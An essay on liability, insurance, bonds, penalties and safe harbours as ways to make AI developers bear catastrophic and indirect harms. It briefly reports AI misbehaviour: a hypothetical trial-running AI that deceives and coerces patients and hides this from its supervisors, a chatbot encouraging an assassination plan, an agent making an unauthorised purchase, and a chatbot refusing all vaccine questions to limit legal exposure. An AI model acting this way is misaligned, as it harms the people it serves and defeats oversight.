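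Weil says in the AXRP interview that current insurance policies tend to top out around $10 billion, enough to cover 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. He calls a risk *uninsurable* if the harm would be too large for either the company or an insurer to pay for. In his paper he put the threshold at $1 trillion, but he would start lower and let developers prove that they can buy more cover. A disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, which neither a developer worth $1.75 trillion nor any insurer could pay.

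### Evidence from oil wells and factories

Studies of other industries suggest companies take less care when they can avoid paying for the harm they cause. A 2001 Texas law required oil and gas producers to buy coverage for environmental damage they could not pay for themselves. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based their prices on a producer's finances and safety record.

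Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effect in Texas. Producers had to comply when they renewed their licences, and they could not manipulate their renewal months, so Boomhower could compare producers already subject to the rule with those not yet subject to it. He also compared the largest 20% of producers with the other 80%. Violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among the small producers but not among the large ones. Many small producers cut their output, those with the worst environmental records left the market, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The judgment-proof problem predicts this difference between small and large producers, because a large producer already expected to pay for its own damage.

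But the cover was often too small to pay for the damage. From 2004 a Texas producer could post a bond of $2 per foot of well depth, according to the state legislature's House Research Organization. That comes to $10,000 for a 5,000-foot well. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* reports that by April 2026 Texas had more than 12,000 wells without a known or solvent owner, 37% more than a year earlier.

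Companies can also keep their assets away from the liability. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company liable for cleaning up a bankrupt subsidiary's toxic site. The ruling changed the law only in areas where courts had taken a broader view of parent companies' liability. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared factories in those areas with factories elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals, using data on 6,953 parent companies.

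Over the five years after the ruling, the affected factories increased their toxic ground pollution by 5% to 9% relative to the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer production changes aimed at reducing pollution. Akey and Appel found no significant change in output or employment, so the factories polluted more because they took less care, not because they produced more. The effect was concentrated in the subsidiaries closest to insolvency, which were the most likely to leave a bill unpaid.

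A company can also get rid of a liability by selling it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026) that low-revenue wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. Transferred wells produce about as much as similar wells that stay with their owners, but the new owners are less likely to seal them.

The evidence on strict liability is more encouraging. Akey and Appel cite a 2002 study by Alberini and Austin that associated strict liability with fewer environmental accidents, but that overall association may hide differences between large and small firms. Akey and Appel also cite Ringleb and Wiggins, who argued in 1990 that the risk of large liabilities leads companies to split off dangerous work. If the work goes to small firms with few assets, strict liability gives them little reason to be careful.

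An AI developer could similarly sell its advice tool through a subsidiary with $100 million. If a court could reach only the subsidiary, the families would collect 1% of the $10 billion they were owed. But an inspector can find an unsealed well and measure toxic waste, while nobody may ever learn that an AI system influenced a ministry. A developer may therefore avoid paying for indirect deaths even if it has enough money.

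### Charging for disasters that have not happened

No court can collect damages after human extinction, and few could collect $10 trillion. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes making developers pay punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk. Unlike the multiplier discussed earlier, which makes up for harm that happened but went unpunished, these damages would cover harm that never happened. The paper is now titled *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish it in 2027, according to Ramakrishnan.

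Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive another $20 million.

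The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*)

- *S* is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- *N* is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct, as a reasonable person would have estimated it at the time of training or release.
- *CP* is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and *CT* is the total compensable harm expected from the same conduct.
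- *EP* is an elasticity, which measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, *EP* is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2.
- *EA* is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

Suppose a system had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. At $10 million a life, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, even ignoring future generations. *N* is a millionth of that, or $80 billion. A plaintiff with 1% of the compensable harm and an average elasticity would receive $80 billion × 1% × 1, or $800 million. If precautions against this plaintiff's injury would reduce the extinction risk half as much as the average, the award would be $400 million.

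The formula discourages a developer from fixing only the visible problem. If the developer of the clinical trial system stopped it from lying to patients but left it willing to deceive people elsewhere, *N* would hardly change. The developer would expect to pay less in compensation but about the same in punitive damages. The exception, which Weil acknowledges, is a developer that prevents every compensable accident. It would pay no punitive damages, even if the catastrophic risk remained.

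#### Can a jury estimate *N*?

Weil suggests testing each route by which a system might cause a catastrophe. One set of tests would estimate the chance that the system could take the route, and another the chance that it would if it could. If the first is 1% and the second is 0.01%, the combined chance is one in a million. Adding up the combined chances for all the routes tested gives a minimum for *N*, because the testers may have missed some routes.

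Such small probabilities are hard to measure. If a system would take a dangerous route once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs would miss it about 90% of the time. A tenfold error in the probability would change the $80 billion to $8 billion or $800 billion. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts' estimates to vary so much that developers may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

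Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly. A regulator has to make it before anything goes wrong, whereas a jury can learn from how the system failed.

Weil's view that juries can be imprecise as long as they are unbiased does not hold when a company can't pay the largest awards. Suppose the right award is $80 billion and the developer has $100 billion. If juries are equally likely to award $8 billion or $152 billion, the average award is right. But the developer could pay only $100 billion of the larger award, so it would pay $54 billion on average.

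#### Would the courts allow it?

The punitive damages in the clinical trial example are 200 times the compensation, far above the single-digit ratios that US courts usually accept. At nine to one, the patients would receive $90 million in punitive damages instead of $2 billion. Weil also admits that most victims of AI could not prove the malice or recklessness required for punitive damages.

He answers that some precedents support high ratios, and that his proposal fits the purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct that compensation alone would not. State courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but neither can override the constitutional limit. Nobody knows whether the courts would accept a ratio of 200 to one, even if a statute set the penalty in advance.

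#### What if there is no small accident first?

A system might behave well until it caused a catastrophe. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his method would not work for risks that are unlikely to produce a smaller accident first.

The method can also charge too little when smaller accidents are possible but unlikely. In Weil's examples, the plaintiffs together receive exactly *N*. If there was a 10% chance that any such accident would happen, the developer expected to pay only $8 billion for an $80 billion risk. The formula can correct for this because *CT* is the *expected* compensable harm. When accidents are unlikely, *CT* is small and the awards rise, in this case to a total of $800 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating *CT* from the harm the system has actually done, which would remove the correction. And many developers could not pay $800 billion.

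### Securing the money in advance

Other proposals require the developer that creates the risk to pay, or to arrange payment, before anyone is hurt. Friedman instead proposes that a legislature make rival developers cover the damages that developer leaves unpaid.

#### Compulsory insurance

Weil would combine liability with compulsory insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a system could do and set the required coverage accordingly. The developer could release the system only if it found an insurance policy it could afford or raised enough capital from investors to insure itself. Weil argues that this would restrain developers who underestimate the danger, because insurers' business depends on caution.

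In the ministry example, a developer with $5 billion would need $11 billion of insurance to pay the $16 billion award, slightly more than Weil says current policies provide. The insurer's expected claim before release would be $13.75 million. If the insurer could check whether the developer had run the safety test, it could offer a discount of that amount. The developer would also save its own expected payment of $6.25 million, so the test would be worth the full $20 million to it. If the insurer could not check, the premium would not depend on testing, and the developer would save only $6.25 million by running the test.

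The Texas law is the best evidence that compulsory cover can change behaviour. But insurers there could check a producer's record of violations, and no comparable record exists for AI advice to governments.

#### The nuclear model

The US nuclear industry has long insured against rare, enormous accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires plant operators to carry insurance but caps their liability. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for the most advanced AI. It would cover events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a fixed limit, and victims could sue no one else.

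Trout points out that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap on liability may reduce the incentive for care less than it seems to. If the law capped liability at $50 billion and made a developer with $5 billion insure the whole amount, victims could collect ten times as much as they could without the law. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mainly lead them to cut back their activity. He expects premiums to be prohibitive without any cap.

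He also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. They would have to pool their money to cover such large risks, as American nuclear insurers do. A pool has no competitors to copy its safety research or take its customers, so it has more reason to pay for research and inspections. The nuclear industry also runs its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When the managers of one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

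Weil rejects the nuclear model because regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, which a cap would pass to the public. His objection is strongest for disasters that cost more than the cap. The 1,000 deaths in the ministry example would cost $10 billion, well below the limits that Trout has in mind.

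#### A state insurer

Trout proposes a compulsory government programme for risks that no private insurer could cover. A developer would pay a fee for each large training run, based on the expected harm. The government would estimate the cost of each kind of disaster, and experts, including developers, would estimate the probabilities in a regular survey.

To encourage honest answers, the government would pay the experts using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if the experts expect 10% of the group to put the chance of some disaster at one in 1,000, and 30% do, everyone who gave that answer would receive a bonus. In theory, an expert who believes that enough of the others are honest can expect to earn the most by answering honestly.

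A developer would still have a reason to understate the risk, since doing so would reduce its fee. Trout proposes either making the survey payments very large or leaving a developer's own answers out of its fee calculation. He would also heavily fine developers that coordinated their answers.

The government would spend some of the fees on safety research, adding the most money to projects with many contributors. Under the usual formula, a project funded by one developer's $4 million contribution would get no extra money, while a project with four contributors giving $1 million each would get another $12 million, for a total of $16 million.

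This programme avoids two weaknesses of Weil's formula, because the developer pays before any accident and no jury has to estimate *N*. But Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the software. He criticises US nuclear fees because they depended on a plant's maximum power, which gave its operator no reward for other precautions. His own fee could have the same fault. If two developers used the same computing power and only one ran the $5 million test, that developer would need an individual discount to pay less. Weil similarly objects to taxing AI systems by size, because two systems of the same size may not be equally dangerous.

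#### Bonds

A bond is money that a company sets aside, or a guarantee that it buys, before starting a dangerous activity. The company gets the money back if it does no harm. Bonds suit oil wells because every well eventually needs sealing, at a cost that engineers can estimate, but states often set the bonds too low. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that the bonds required in 11 of 13 states would not cover the average cost of sealing an abandoned well. Utah now requires larger bonds from producers with more wells at risk of abandonment, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026).

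If the developer could have earned 10% a year on its money, setting aside the $16 billion bond needed in the ministry example would cost it $1.6 billion a year, to guard against an expected harm of $20 million. The regulator might also have to hold the bond for decades if the vaccine protected against a disease that develops slowly, such as cervical cancer. Few developers could afford this, and those that could are the least likely to be judgment-proof. A smaller bond might still help stop a company from selling advice through a subsidiary with no assets.

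### Fines and prison for executives

An executive can go to prison even if the company is bankrupt. Personal fines are less useful against very large harms, because an executive with $50 million could pay for only five deaths at $10 million each.

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which is hard to find when software did the damage. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II and was arrested with a crossbow in 2021. A chatbot made with the app Replika had called his plan "very wise". The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not focus on whether the company behind the app was liable. Krook points out that a person who encouraged Chail like this would probably have been guilty as an accessory, but a chatbot cannot have criminal intent.

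Krook proposes holding developers responsible through corporate governance duties and through strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risk. Prosecutors do not have to prove intent for a strict liability offence, so if such an offence carried a prison sentence, an executive might be jailed for a flaw that thorough testing had missed. A narrower law could reserve prison for executives who knowingly hid a dangerous flaw or lied to a regulator about a test.

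### Which tools could cover indirect deaths

Most of these tools ensure there is money to pay a claim that the victims have already won. They add little when the victims are unlikely to have a claim at all, as with election interference. Insurers base premiums on the judgments they expect to pay, so if families almost never win such cases, the premium for that risk will be close to zero. The table applies this to the ministry example.

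| Tool | What makes the developer pay | Could it cover the ministry's deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Weil's punitive damages | A successful suit over a smaller harm | Only if the families win |
| Compulsory insurance | A premium based on expected judgments | Only as far as the families can win |
| Nuclear model | A premium, under a statute that sets strict liability | Yes, if the statute includes deaths that follow an official's decision and the families can prove causation |
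| State insurer | A fee before training | Yes, without proof about any particular decision |
| Bond | A deposit, which it loses after a judgment | Only as far as the families can win |
| Criminal penalties | A conviction | Yes, if the crime is hiding a flaw or lying about a test |

A state insurer could set a developer's fee by asking its experts how likely the model's errors are to lead a government into a decision that kills 1,000 people. Nobody would have to prove what changed a particular minister's mind. The same method could cover election interference, although a US court might object to a fee that depended on a model's political views. The government could reduce that risk by basing the fee on how often the model gets public health facts wrong.

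The experts would still be partly guessing, because researchers know little about how much AI advice changes official decisions. If the advice raised the chance of ending the programme by one percentage point instead of 20, the right fee would be $1 million instead of $20 million. A fine for skipping the safety test would depend less on that estimate, and most developers could afford it.

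## Clear penalty rules and open standards

A government can fine a developer for skipping a safety test only if it has told developers which test to run. Negligence law instead requires reasonable care, and a court decides after the deaths what reasonable care would have been. Lawmakers can also combine these approaches. A penalty law has to settle what conduct it requires, what event triggers the penalty, how large the penalty is, and who pays it. Lawmakers can fix any of these in advance and leave the rest to a court.

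| Law | Required conduct | Triggering event | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit with a set fine | Fixed | Fixed: driving too fast | Fixed | Fixed: the driver |
| Negligence | Open: reasonable care | Partly open: harm that carelessness caused | Open: the loss, as a jury values it | Open: whoever the court finds at fault |
| $20 million fine for skipping a named test | Fixed | Fixed: releasing the system untested | Fixed | Fixed: the developer |
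| Strict liability at $10 million per death | None | Partly open: deaths that a court traces to the advice | Fixed per death | Fixed: the developer |

If the law defines the required conduct precisely, the penalty amount can be approximate. Living Economics' *Prices and Sanctions?*, which draws on a 1984 article by Robert Cooter, explains that a penalty for crossing a legal line makes the offender's costs jump at the line, whereas a price for harm causes no such jump. Because of the jump, the size of the penalty matters less than putting the line in the right place. If inspectors catch every violation, any fine above $5 million, whether $6 million or $60 million, will persuade the developer in the ministry example to run a $5 million test that the law names.

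A charge per death doesn't require the law to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, but the amount has to be about right. If it were as low as the compensation in the *Williams* case, the developer would skip the test.

### Deciding before or after the harm

In the usual economic comparison, Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), a law is a *rule* if lawmakers settle its content before people act and a *standard* if a court settles it afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, because everyone subject to them has to predict what a court will require and the court then has to decide it. The distinction doesn't depend on how detailed the law is, since a rule can be one line long and a court can apply a standard in great detail.

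Suppose a regulator would spend $10 million studying advice tools and writing a testing rule, and each use of the rule would cost $500,000 in legal and expert fees. A standard of reasonable care would cost almost nothing to write, but each use would cost $2.5 million. The rule is cheaper overall if people use it more than five times.

Rare and varied harms seem to call for a standard, because a rule-maker would have to foresee bad advice about vaccines, dams, food reserves and evacuation orders, and most of that work would go to waste. But a developer uses the law every time it decides whether a system is ready for release, even if nobody ever sues. Releases are common and similar in many ways, so it may be worth writing a rule about keeping logs or testing factual accuracy, while leaving a court to decide whether a developer should have foreseen a particular error about a particular disease.

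Courts work out what a standard requires by deciding cases, and waiting for those cases is more dangerous when the potential harms are very large. Here, the first case might come only after 1,000 deaths. Weil points out that a legislature can announce penalties before the first disaster, whereas a court can only decide the cases people bring to it. He adds that if AI capabilities advance very quickly, early lawsuits may not finish in time to influence developers at all.

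Announcing a penalty can change what developers do even if it doesn't change how courts would eventually rule. Suppose developers think there is a one in five chance that a court would make them pay the $20 million for deaths like those in the ministry example. Their expected payment is $4 million, so they skip the $5 million test. If a statute persuades them that the chance is one in two, their expected payment rises to $10 million and they run the test.

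Developers also have to believe that a regulator will impose the penalties it announces. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that an additional fine for water pollution reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. They attribute this to the regulator's stronger reputation, which deterred plants that had not been fined. This is good evidence that companies respond to penalties they have seen a regulator impose. A statute about deaths from policy advice might go unused for a decade, so a regulator could build a reputation more easily by fining developers that skip required tests.

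### When nobody knows where the line is

A vague legal standard can make companies either more or less careful, according to *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985). A company that might escape liability has less reason to take care. But if extra care also makes a court less likely to find the company at fault, the company benefits both from reducing the harm and from making it more likely that somebody else will bear it.

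Suppose the standard $5 million test would reduce the expected harm from $20 million to $8 million, and an extended $8 million test would reduce it to $6 million. The extra $3 million would prevent only $2 million more in expected harm, so the developer should run the standard test.

In the first case, the developer knows that courts will punish an untested release and accept the extended test, but thinks they are equally likely to accept or reject the standard test. In the second, courts are erratic. They hold the developer liable 30% of the time if it runs no test, 20% if it runs the standard test and 10% if it runs the extended one. In both cases, a liable developer pays for all the harm.

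| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Cost to society | Developer's cost, first case | Developer's cost, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | $6 million |
| Standard | $5 million | $8 million | $13 million | $9 million | $6.6 million |
| Extended | $8 million | $6 million | $14 million | $8 million | $8.6 million |

The developer takes too much care in the first case, because spending another $3 million saves it $4 million in expected damages. In the second case it takes too little, because testing does not improve the developer's chances in court enough to pay for itself.

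Calfee and Craswell state the general condition as a formula. Let *x* be the riskiness of the company's conduct, *L*(*x*) the expected harm and *F*(*x*) the chance that a court holds the company liable. A prime marks the rate at which each rises with *x*, and *x*\* is the level that is best for society. Starting from *x*\*, the company has a reason to be more careful than it should be if

*F*′(*x*\*) × *L*(*x*\*) > [1 − *F*(*x*\*)] × *L*′(*x*\*)

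The left side is what the company saves because slightly safer conduct makes it less likely to be held liable for the harm that remains. The right side is the part of the reduction in harm that does not benefit the company, because the company might have escaped liability for that harm anyway. If the right side is larger, the company takes too little care.

In Calfee and Craswell's model, the distortion can arise even if judges are as likely to be too strict as too lenient, and companies may take too much care or too little. Too little is most likely when the right precautions would remove almost all the risk, because little harm then remains for the company to avoid paying for. Companies may therefore take too little care over flaws that a cheap test would nearly eliminate.

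Changing the damages can correct the problem, but the right change depends on the case. Halving them in the first case reduces the developer's cost to $7 million with the standard test and $8 million with the extended one, so it chooses the standard test. In the second case, doubling them leads the developer to choose the standard test. The usual multiplier, one divided by the chance of liability, would be too large in both cases. In the second it would be five, and the developer would switch from no test to the extended one.

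Courts could also charge a careless developer only for the additional harm its carelessness caused. In the first case, a developer that ran the standard test when the court required the extended one would owe $2 million instead of $8 million, and would have no reason to overspend. Under this measure of damages, Calfee and Craswell find that uncertainty leads only to too little care. Negligence law partly follows this approach when it requires the families to prove that the skipped test would have prevented the deaths.

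Companies have their own reasons to want clearer law. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) reports that greater uncertainty harms businesses when regulators are more likely to pursue worse violations. A developer in that position might lobby for clear rules as eagerly as a safety campaigner, although it would probably prefer different ones.

### What happens around a threshold

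A numerical threshold is the clearest kind of trigger for a penalty, but it can lead developers to spend safety money in the wrong place. Suppose a statute charges developers $10 million for each death, counting from the first, but only if at least 100 people die. A developer sells two products, each with a 1% chance of a deadly flaw.

The flaw in the first product would kill 110 people, and a $5 million safeguard would reduce that to 95. Because the flaw has only a 1% chance of causing these deaths, preventing 15 of them is worth $1.5 million, less than the safeguard costs. But the safeguard also brings the developer below the threshold and eliminates a $1.1 billion penalty, which saves the developer $11 million on average.

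The flaw in the second product would kill 90 people, and a $5 million safeguard would reduce that to 10. Preventing those 80 deaths is worth $8 million, but the developer would owe nothing with or without the safeguard, so it doesn't buy it. It does buy the safeguard for the first product, which costs more than it is worth.

The law could instead charge only for deaths beyond the first 99. The penalty for 110 deaths would then be $110 million. Avoiding that penalty would save the developer only $1.1 million on average, so the developer would no longer buy the first safeguard. But it would still skip the second, because it would pay nothing for the first 99 deaths. Only a charge that begins with the first death solves both problems.

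A developer seldom knows in advance whether a flaw would kill 95 people or 110. That uncertainty makes it harder to keep deaths just below the penalty threshold, but it gives the developer no reason to prevent disasters that are certain to be small.

After the deaths, the threshold gives both sides a reason to dispute the count. If the families' epidemiologist estimates 105 deaths and the developer's estimates 95, more than $1 billion depends on which one the court believes. Indirect harm makes these disputes worse, because researchers often have to estimate the deaths from population data. For a cervical cancer vaccine, the total might not reach 100 until long after the ministry's decision. The developer could also dispute what counts as one event. If 20 regional health boards followed the same bad advice and 50 people died in each region, a court might treat this as one disaster with 1,000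 deaths or as 20 separate incidents, each below the threshold.

Thresholds save regulators from spending time on trivial cases. A legislature could keep that advantage by using the threshold only to decide which developers must run expensive tests, and making developers pay for every death. Developers near the threshold would have a reason to understate the risk of their systems, but the threshold of 100 would not affect what they owed once people had died.

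### When a fine becomes a price

The best-known evidence that a clear penalty can backfire comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. The contract with parents mentioned no consequence for lateness.

The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres posted a notice announcing a fine of 10 shekels, or about $2.70, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. At the start of the 17th week, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

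| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say their data do not distinguish between them. Parents may have feared an unstated punishment, such as losing their child's place, and then learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Or they may have thought of the teacher's extra time as a favour they should not abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy.

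Both explanations could apply to AI developers. A small fixed fine for releasing an untested system might reassure a developer that feared a ruinous lawsuit. It might also make the company's engineers feel that paying the fine settles the matter. A developer that could save $5 million by skipping the test would still come out $4 million ahead after paying a $1 million fine.

There are good reasons to doubt that the result applies to large penalties. The fine was less than a babysitter charged for an hour, so it was a cheap way to get extra child care. The parents who paid it also saw the teachers every day. Gneezy and Rustichini themselves expect that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. In later online surveys that described the situation, respondents said a fine would make them less likely to be late, although people may not act as they say they would.

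*Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2019) gives some support to the idea that people can treat a fine as a price. In the experiment, participants took payment for a task and could then leave the work to a partner. Having to compensate the partner did not change how much work participants did on average, but it made generous participants less likely to do the work and selfish ones more likely. When the money went to the experimenter instead, it looked more like a penalty than a purchase, and the generous participants did more of the work.

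A company that maximises profit should behave more like the selfish participants, and the drop in water pollution after fines suggests that companies respond as deterrence theory predicts. But AI companies also employ engineers who care about safety. If those engineers lose an argument over testing because the legal department has already budgeted for the fine, the penalty has done some of the same damage as the fines in Haifa.

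Treating a penalty as a price is harmless if the penalty matches the harm, because the developer then skips only the tests that cost more than the harm they prevent. It becomes dangerous when the penalty is far below the harm, especially if paying it also protects the developer from lawsuits.

### What a checklist can protect

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability in return for meeting stated requirements. Ball (2025), in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, argues that AI developers should consider accepting one as a compromise, because courts could otherwise impose sweeping liability that no legislature had voted for. One version would create a public or private regulator whose technical standards developers would have to meet. In the other, companies or a standards body would publish best practices, and developers who followed them would be protected. A start-up with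 a better idea could depart from the practices and rely on its insurance instead.

In the earlier example of uncertain courts, suppose a safe harbour fully protects any developer that runs the standard test. Running the test then costs the developer $5 million, less than any other choice in either case. The developer that was overspending stops, and the one that was skipping the test runs it.

Now suppose the checklist requires only $1 million of documentation and no test. The developer completes the paperwork and does nothing more, leaving $20 million of expected harm. A safe harbour with a weak checklist can therefore be worse than a vague law. In the first case, fear of the courts led the developer to run the extended test, so the safe harbour raises the expected harm from $6 million to $20 million.

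In several areas, US law reduces or removes a company's liability if the company can show that it has an effective internal compliance programme. The legal scholar Krawiec finds little evidence that such programmes deter misconduct and a growing body of evidence that they do not. The programmes may mostly serve to make the company look respectable and lower its legal bills. AI developers might treat a safety checklist the same way if inspectors only checked that the documents existed.

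#### A checklist that comes too early

Even a demanding checklist covers only the risks its authors knew about. Suppose that a year after the checklist is published, researchers discover that advice tools misread outbreak figures in very long documents. The flaw adds $12 million of expected harm, and $3 million of retraining would remove it. A developer that had to pay for the harm would retrain its system, but a fully protected developer would gain nothing from retraining until someone updated the checklist. The protected developer would also have little reason to look for such flaws or to tell the checklist's authors about any it found.

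Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers this danger serious because AI capabilities can outpace safety tools within weeks or months, so an audit may be out of date before it expires. His example is Operator, an OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on groceries without permission. OpenAI had built safeguards against that kind of purchase and had cleared the agent for limited release. If a leading developer did not foresee that its own safeguard would fail, an outside certifier might not have either.

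Haykel also examines who would certify developers. A California bill, SB 813, proposed letting private organisations audit developers and grant certification, which developers could use as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. These organisations would need developers as customers, so they might compete by being lenient. The state's attorney general could withdraw a lenient organisation's licence, but would need enough technical knowledge to recognise the problem. And because certification would be voluntary, the developers with the riskiest products might not apply.

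Letting the industry write the checklist creates a similar problem. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand ruled on a case in which two tugboats without working radios to receive weather forecasts had lost their barges in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. If the law had protected anyone who followed common practice, tug owners could have avoided liability as long as none of them supplied radios.

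#### Limiting the protection

Protection is easiest to justify when experts understand the danger, an independent tester can measure it, and the checklist covers the failure that caused the deaths. A test of whether an advice tool invents disease statistics could qualify, but a general promise to manage catastrophic risk could not, because nobody could tell whether a developer had kept it.

The protection should also end when the developer learns of a danger that the checklist misses. That condition could discourage developers from looking, so the same rule would need to apply to dangers that a reasonable search would have found. This brings back some of the uncertainty that the safe harbour was meant to remove, but a developer that had run every listed test would still know that no court could fault it for those tests.

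A legislature could reduce damages instead of eliminating them. If completing the checklist halved what a developer owed, the undiscovered flaw would cost it $6 million on average, and spending $3 million on retraining would still be worthwhile. The legislature could also treat the completed checklist as evidence of care that the families can rebut. Haykel suggests a presumption against the developer. If a plaintiff showed that an AI agent had caused harm by departing from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the developer would be liable unless it could prove otherwise. Courts could then use the same document as a minimum standard without treating compliance as sufficient.

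Ball accepts that liability alone does little to prevent the most extreme disasters, because managers tend to ignore such costs. He suggests collective insurance or narrow technical standards for those disasters. A required test has an advantage because managers who ignore a small chance of a $10 billion judgment may still notice that they cannot release a product without a certificate.

### Which parts to fix in advance

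The safest parts of the law to specify in advance are who pays and how much they owe for each death. A developer that knows it will owe $10 million per death can reduce what it owes by preventing deaths, including through methods no regulator has thought of. It can also try to hide its role or sell through a subsidiary with no assets, but leaving the amount vague would not prevent either.

Rules that require specific conduct work well as a minimum standard but don't fully define care. In the ministry example, a regulator could require the $5 million test and fine any developer that skipped it, without promising that the test was enough. If the test found no problems but an engineer later noticed the system inventing outbreak reports, the developer would still have to fix the problem or face penalties for the resulting deaths.

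What triggers a penalty is the hardest part of the rule to make clear, because developers can try to stay just under any precise number of deaths. A law can instead define the trigger by the kind of harm, such as any death that results from an official relying on false information from the system. Courts would still have to decide what the official relied on. But the dispute would be about what caused the deaths rather than whether there were enough of them, and developers can influence the cause by making their systems more accurate.

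## How liability changes testing, disclosure and product choices

Penalties can make developers less willing to look for dangers in their own systems, because test results and internal warnings can be used as evidence against them in court. Developers can also change their products in ways that reduce their legal costs without making anyone safer, for example by having a chatbot refuse all questions about vaccines.

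### When test results become evidence

The $5 million test in the ministry example removes the flaw completely, so its records do the developer no harm. But a test may find a problem that the developer can only partly fix. Suppose a $1 million investigation would uncover the flaw, and a cheap repair would then cut the expected harm from $20 million to $10 million. The families have a 20% chance of winning if there is no record of the flaw, and a 60% chance if they can show a jury that the developer knew about it.

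If the developer doesn't investigate, it expects to pay 20% of $20 million in damages, or $4 million. If it investigates, it pays $1 million to do so and expects to pay 60% of $10 million in damages, for a total of $7 million. It therefore saves $3 million by not investigating, even though investigating would prevent $10 million of harm.

Ramakrishnan finds the same incentive in lawsuits over toxic substances and other dangerous products. A company's records can help victims prove causation and can expose the company to punitive damages by showing that it knew of the risk. He thinks the problem is worse for AI. Regulators can require makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods to test their products or report dangers, but AI developers face no comparable regime. Society also depends on AI developers to discover the risks because they employ most of the experts. He therefore calls liability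 on its own "in certain respects perverse".

Strict liability would not solve this. Evidence of blame would still tend to raise the award, and evidence of causation would be even more damaging to the developer, because families would no longer also have to prove carelessness.

*Operational Agency* notes that courts have long accepted internal safety reports as proof of what a company knew. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers have a reason to suppress records of danger unless the law requires documentation. It cites a lawyers' guide to writing company documents that minimise litigation risk. The guide discusses an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design problem.

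Two trials in March 2026 showed how costly such records can be. Meta, the owner of Instagram, had hired social scientists more than a decade earlier to study how its services affected users. A former executive testified that their findings seemed to contradict the company's public statements (Vanian, 2026, *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*). In the Los Angeles trial, jurors voted 10–2 that Meta and YouTube knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages (Stanford Law School, *Architectural Negligence*).

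Eberly warns in *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* that some AI companies may now be less willing to fund research into harm. The verdicts against Meta don't show that any company has cut such research. They also punished a failure to warn, so a company that acted on its findings would have had a better defence.

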